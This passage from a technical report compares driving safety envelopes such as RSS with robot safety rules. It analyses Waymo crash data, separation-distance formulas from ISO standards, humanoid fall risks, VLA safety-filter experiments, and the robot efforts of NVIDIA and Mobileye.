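Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, handled the reporting problem differently, by reading the descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless and supervised cars and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower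 in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study used human crash rates for whole urban areas, which may understate the benefit in San Francisco if Waymo drove mostly in the city's busier parts.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures because they have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*) found that 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved an empty vehicle, and that this accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag figures are the stronger answer because they show a similar reduction.

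Waymo's totals also combine many software versions, the practice Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected to. Waymo defends it as common in vehicle-safety research and notes that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. But a bad release could go unnoticed in the total. A new version with ten times the average rate of serious injuries would still have a better than even chance of causing none in five million miles.

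### What the crash data say about a rule envelope

Rear-end crashes are the closest thing to a test of a following-distance rule. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Jang compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, for all US operators that report to the federal regulator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was hit.

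A rule envelope would produce this pattern, but so would any attentive driver who kept a long gap. Needless hard braking could also contribute by making other drivers hit the automated car more often. Jang finds no sign of this, because automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This does not rule it out, since a car hit while braking hard is still moving.

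Other large reductions have little to do with distance rules. Waymo counts 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72. RSS governs how a car behaves towards other road users, so most of this reduction must have other causes, such as never driving drunk, keeping to the speed limit or having good maps. These also reduce collisions with other vehicles, so crash totals don't show how much of that reduction comes from a safety layer.

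Waymo's human benchmark compares the safety of the whole service with that of the drivers it replaces. Measuring the effect of the safety envelope would require driving the same car on the same roads with and without it. The simulator tests make that comparison, but simulated traffic may not behave like real traffic.

Comparing injury crashes with and without a safety envelope on public roads would take a very long time. If the envelope prevented a fifth of the injury crashes that a car like Waymo's would otherwise have, an operator would need to drive about 420 million miles with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is more than three times Waymo's total so far. The operator would also have to put cars on the road with a safety layer switched off.

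A cheaper method is to record every intervention and simulate what would have happened without it. The situations are real, but the result depends on a simulated guess about what other drivers would have done next. Operators could at least publish how often the envelope intervenes and how often another vehicle hits the car from behind within a few seconds. Those figures would give the rate of needless braking and the harm it does, using recorded crashes instead of simulated ones.

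## What carries over to general-purpose robots

The driving rules depend on features of road traffic. Lanes show where other vehicles will be, shared conventions determine who goes first, vehicles can do little except speed up, slow down and steer, and every contact is a failure. A robot arm in a factory has some of these advantages, and a humanoid in a home has almost none.

### Roads, factories and kitchens

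RSS uses lanes to split every conflict into a distance along the road and a distance across it. An arm with seven joints has no such axes, and its elbow can swing into a shelf while its hand stays still. A safety envelope for an arm therefore has to cover each link in three dimensions.

There is also no agreed rule for whether a person carrying a saucepan or a robot carrying laundry goes first through a kitchen door, and a toddler would not know such a rule even if it existed. Under RSS, a driver can be at fault for failing to respond properly, but a robot's designers cannot count on any particular response from the people nearby. A guarantee that the robot will never be at fault means little if only the robot has duties.

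A car never needs to touch another road user, but a household robot has to wipe tables, take cups out of people's hands and perhaps help somebody out of a chair. A rule that kept it clear of everything would stop it from doing these tasks. eWeek's *Nvidia's New 'Halos' System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* makes the same point about warehouse humanoids, which have to lift things and hand them to workers.

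A robot can also do harm without hitting anyone, for example by leaving a hob on or giving somebody the wrong tablets. Cars have similar failures, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving into a flooded road, but there are probably many more of them in a home. Stopping does not always help, because an arm that freezes while pouring from a kettle keeps pouring, and one that freezes with its gripper closed on a finger keeps squeezing.

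Robots do have the advantage of being slow. An arm moving at 1 metre per second has 1/625 as much kinetic energy per kilogram as a car moving at 25 metres per second, and it can stop in a few tenths of a second. A factory can also fence off its robots, train its staff and install extra sensors, but a carmaker can't do the same for a city.

### Speed-and-separation monitoring

The closest equivalent of a safe following distance in robotics is speed-and-separation monitoring. The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It requires the robot to come to a standstill before anyone can reach it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms, which add up to a required distance of

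d = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + s + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes time tᵣ to react and then time tₛ to stop, covering a distance *s* while stopping. *C* allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person and a robot move towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds, over 0.15 metres, and the margins add 0.3 metres. The table compares each term with the RSS distance for two cars that approach each other.

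| Part of the distance | Robot rule | Example (m) | RSS, oncoming cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine moves before it reacts | vᵣtᵣ | 0.10 | v₁ρ + ½aρ² |
| Machine brakes | s | 0.15 | (v₁ + aρ)²/(2c) |
| Other party moves | vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) | 0.64 | v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)²/(2b) |
| Reach and measurement errors | C + Z | 0.30 | None |
| Total | | 1.19 | |

RSS assumes that the machine accelerates at the maximum allowed rate until it reacts, while the robot rule does not. But the robot rule includes margins for sensing errors, which designers have to add to RSS themselves.

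The two rules differ most in how they treat the other party. RSS assumes that an oncoming driver will respond and brake, whereas the robot rule allows for a person who keeps walking towards the robot the whole time. But the robot rule only includes movement up to the moment the robot stops, so it doesn't cover a person who then walks into the motionless arm. RSS includes movement until both parties have stopped. With Mobileye's figures for pedestrians, that would require a total distance of about 3 metres, including 2.7 metres for the person alone.

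NVIDIA's researchers rejected the same requirement for cars as too strict for a crowded motorway. The requirement suits a robot arm much better, because the arm stops in under half a second and loses little work by waiting.

The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a machine to place protective equipment. It is an ordinary pace, close to the average speeds at crosswalks that the IEEE group found, so the rule's own reasonable worst case is mild. Someone running at 4.6 metres per second, the speed of the group's jaywalker, would cover 1.84 metres before the robot in the example stopped, and the required distance would double to 2.4 metres.

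A robot can work closer to people if it slows down. If the arm in the example always brakes at the same rate, it may move at about 0.5 metres per second when a person is 0.8 metres away, and must stand still at 0.46 metres, so it could never hand anybody a cup. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) turns the rule into a barrier function by predicting the smallest distance between person and robot while the robot stops. It also accounts for the person accelerating during that time, whereas the classic version assumes the person moves at a constant speed.

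For work that needs contact, ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to touch people if it stays within limits on force, pressure and speed. These limits suit a smooth arm much better than one holding a knife or a hot pan.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066 and puts the separation formulas in an annex that anyone claiming compliance must follow. It also requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is similar to the reasonable worst case in driving. But its first part excludes consumer robots for the home, service robots that deal with the public, and applications with mobile platforms, so it does not cover the general-purpose robots that most need such a rule.

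### Why a two-legged robot cannot simply stop

Cutting the power makes an ordinary factory machine safe, but it makes a walking robot fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, because machinery standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. The safe state of a two-legged robot is a balanced standstill, which requires working motors and balance software.

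Getting to that standstill is also harder than braking. In the usual simplified model, a walking robot is an inverted pendulum with its weight at height *h* above the supporting foot. A robot moving at speed *v* can come to rest by putting its next foot a distance

v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, with the weight 0.8 metres up, this is 29 centimetres. If a person's foot or the edge of a stair is there, the robot has to step somewhere else and keep moving. RSS and SFF both depend on braking being available at every moment, and for a walking robot it isn't.

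A falling robot can also hit someone beyond the separation distance. A robot 1.7 metres tall that topples forwards could hit a person 1.5 metres away, which is more than the 1.2-metre separation distance in the earlier example.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested how much of a conventional safety system still works with such a robot. Their Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes along a conveyor in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. When someone crossed a light curtain on the open side or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless command and the robot stopped and stood balanced. It did the same if it lost the connection.

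Engineers can calculate how often the first parts of such a chain fail. In a comparable Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, detection and decision together fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours. Engineers can also calculate a failure rate for the two switches that then cut the power, but nobody has one for the balance software at the end of the humanoid's chain. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no safety rating for the whole cell.

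Researchers have also trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely and to intervene before it loses that ability. This is the Simplex idea of a recovery region, but the boundary is learned, so the network gives a probability that the robot can stop safely rather than a proof.

ISO 25785-1 will be the first part of a standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, which is an early stage. Novanta takes part in the working group, and its *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so the standard should arrive around the middle of 2028. The first part will cover workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular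 applications. For household robots, ISO points to an older standard, ISO 13482.

### Safety filters on robot models

A vision-language-action model is the robotic counterpart of an end-to-end driving model. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the cabinet" and produces movement commands. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier function to one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. The system, AEGIS, uses a second model to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the images, and depth data give its position. AEGIS then fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's gripper, and changes π0.5's command as little as possible to keep the two apart.

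The margin *h* is roughly the distance between the ellipsoids, and γ is 10 per second. So when the ellipsoids are 5 centimetres apart, the gap may close at no more than about half a metre per second.

In a simulated test of 1,600 runs of household tasks, with obstacles placed near the target or in the arm's path, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%. Avoiding collisions also helped the arm complete tasks, because knocking over a carton often hides or moves the object it is supposed to pick up. On the longest tasks, though, the completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

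Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle if the software identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. More than 30% of runs still ended in a collision. The researchers attribute these collisions to perception errors and to the rest of the arm, which AEGIS doesn't guard.

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, put five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm. They tracked the obstacle, updating its position four times a second. The table gives averages over six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle. A collision here means the arm shifted the obstacle by more than a millimetre.

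| Share of runs (%) | No filter | AEGIS | Five ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.6 | 35.7 | 27.3 |
| Arm touched the obstacle | 53.9 | 23.6 | 13.2 |
| Task completed | 62.9 | 62.6 | 61.4 |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.4 | 44.9 | 50.4 |

They also ran 32 trials on a small real arm, 16 with the filter and 16 without it. The obstacles included one carried by hand across the arm's path. The arm touched an obstacle in 3 trials with the filter and 11 without it, and it completed the task in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without it. The drop in contacts is probably too large to be due to chance.

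Some of the remaining collisions have causes other than perception and missing coverage. When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and position, the arm still collided in 14.4% of runs. The elbow and upper arm had no protection, and the software only estimates how each link will move when the gripper does. If no command satisfies all the limits at once, the system carries out the model's original command, whereas a driving envelope would brake.

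The filter also changed about a quarter of all commands, although a filter should leave the main controller alone most of the time. The model plans ten commands at a time and cannot account for the corrections until it plans the next ten. Hu and colleagues found that after avoiding an obstacle, the arm was sometimes at a height that was rare in the training data, and the model then failed to return to the task. A driving model has the same difficulty after an envelope brakes for it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes training on more diverse demonstrations so that a robot can cope with a filter's interventions.

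### The case for learned safety

A keep-out zone cannot describe most of what matters in a kitchen. A robot should hold an egg without dropping or breaking it, and no minimum distance from the egg can express that. Agarwal and Raghunathan exclude tasks that require contact with the hazard, because these need more than a zone the arm may not enter.

Some engineers therefore argue that robots should learn what is safe the same way they learn the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a test in which a robot must move an open bag without spilling it. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled it. A filter that took over only at the last moment prevented most of the lifting but allowed little other movement. The learned barrier function removed the lifting part of each command and let the robot slide the bag along the table. It would be hard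 to write a formula for "about to spill", but a network can learn one from examples.

The argument is strong for objects, but a learned filter loses some of the advantages of an envelope. As with learned boundaries for cars, the proof no longer covers every state. The filter worked well only when its training data included examples from the model it was guarding. If that is generally true, engineers would have to retrain and recheck the filter whenever they changed the model, whereas a driving envelope stays the same when the planner changes.

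The argument is weaker for protecting people's bodies. Robots can measure contact force and distance to a person directly, and the existing limits on both are simple to write down. Designers could keep those limits as a fixed outer boundary and let a learned filter protect objects such as eggs and bags within it, much as Censi and colleagues suggested fixing the top rules for a car and learning the rest.

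### NVIDIA and Mobileye

In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which extends its safety system for cars to industrial robots and humanoids. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is using it to detect people. NVIDIA has mainly carried over chips, operating software and development methods, and its description of the system does not mention the Safety Force Field. The final safety decision runs on a part of the chip that has its own power supply and clock, separate from the hardware that runs the AI.

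NVIDIA's example is an automated forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's sensors often mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. Cameras on the warehouse walls monitor the loading area. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect no workers, the software switches off the forklift's onboard protection. If a worker enters the area or a camera's view degrades, the software switches it back on.

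In 2019 NVIDIA's researchers kept traffic signs out of SFF so that a misread sign could never switch off the collision check. Here, failing to detect a worker can switch it off. NVIDIA reduces the risk with several cameras and a monitor for unfamiliar or blocked images. But the software also waits for high confidence before it passes on an event, and discards events that arrive late. This is sensible for a message that an area is clear, but weak or late evidence should be enough for a message that somebody has walked in. Delay also matters because a forklift moving at 2 metres per second and a worker walking towards it at 1.6 would get 1.8 metres closer if the chain took half a second to restore protection.

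Mobileye moved into humanoids by buying Mentee Robotics, which Shashua had co-founded and chaired. Mobileye (2026) announced the $900 million deal in January, with series production planned for 2028, and completed it later in the year, according to its second-quarter results. In the announcement, Mobileye named RSS among the technologies that would provide a foundation for "defining, verifying, and enforcing safe behavior" in humanoids.

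By September the claim was narrower. A post by Mobileye (2026) describes RSS as foundational "for automotive applications". For the humanoid, it mentions hands that can sense touch and that a person can push back. Such hands make contact less dangerous, but they are not a checkable rule. Neither document explains what a proper response would be in a room without lanes or right of way.

### What robot makers can take from driving

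The numbers in a rule matter more than its form. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a top speed of 0.8 metres per second for the person, because the workspace is small, and 0.3 metres per second for the arm. With steady braking, these speeds and the paper's other figures give a separation distance of about 35 centimetres, less than a third of the distance in the earlier example. Both distances come from the same standard, so a claim to follow it means little without the values used.

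The values also change as a robot ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates a required distance of 1.90 metres for a robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If wear or a heavy load halved the braking, the distance would rise to 2.95 metres. The paper recommends checking measurements from daily operation against the range that engineers validated, much as a car has to recognise when it has left its operational design domain.

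A filter also needs its own source of information about the surroundings. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter that locates hazards using the attention of the robot's own model, meaning the parts of the image that most influence it. This needs little extra computing, but the filter may miss hazards that the model misses. NVIDIA's wall cameras are a better source because they view the scene from a different place, provided that they only add protection.

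Robot designers have to choose the fallback before the filter, because robots have no single fallback action equivalent to a car's braking. An arm holding a kettle should first tilt it upright, and a humanoid needs a clear place for its next step. Designers also need a rule for restarting. In the Siemens cell, the robot may not move again until an operator has cleared the cause and confirmed the restart. Cruise's car set off again 0.05 seconds after it had stopped, with a pedestrian underneath. Requiring confirmation can cause delays, as the queues for Waymo's operators in San Francisco showed, but these matter less in a factory, where a stopped robot doesn't block ambulances.

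Developers should also count the work that a filter prevents. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed at its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a smaller loss from a separation rule around a factory robot. Each link had a protective sphere that grew as the robot sped up, and the software recalculated the spheres ten times a second. The rule's interventions made production take 11% longer, which adds about 53 minutes to an eight-hour job. A fixed zone around the whole robot would have stopped it more often.
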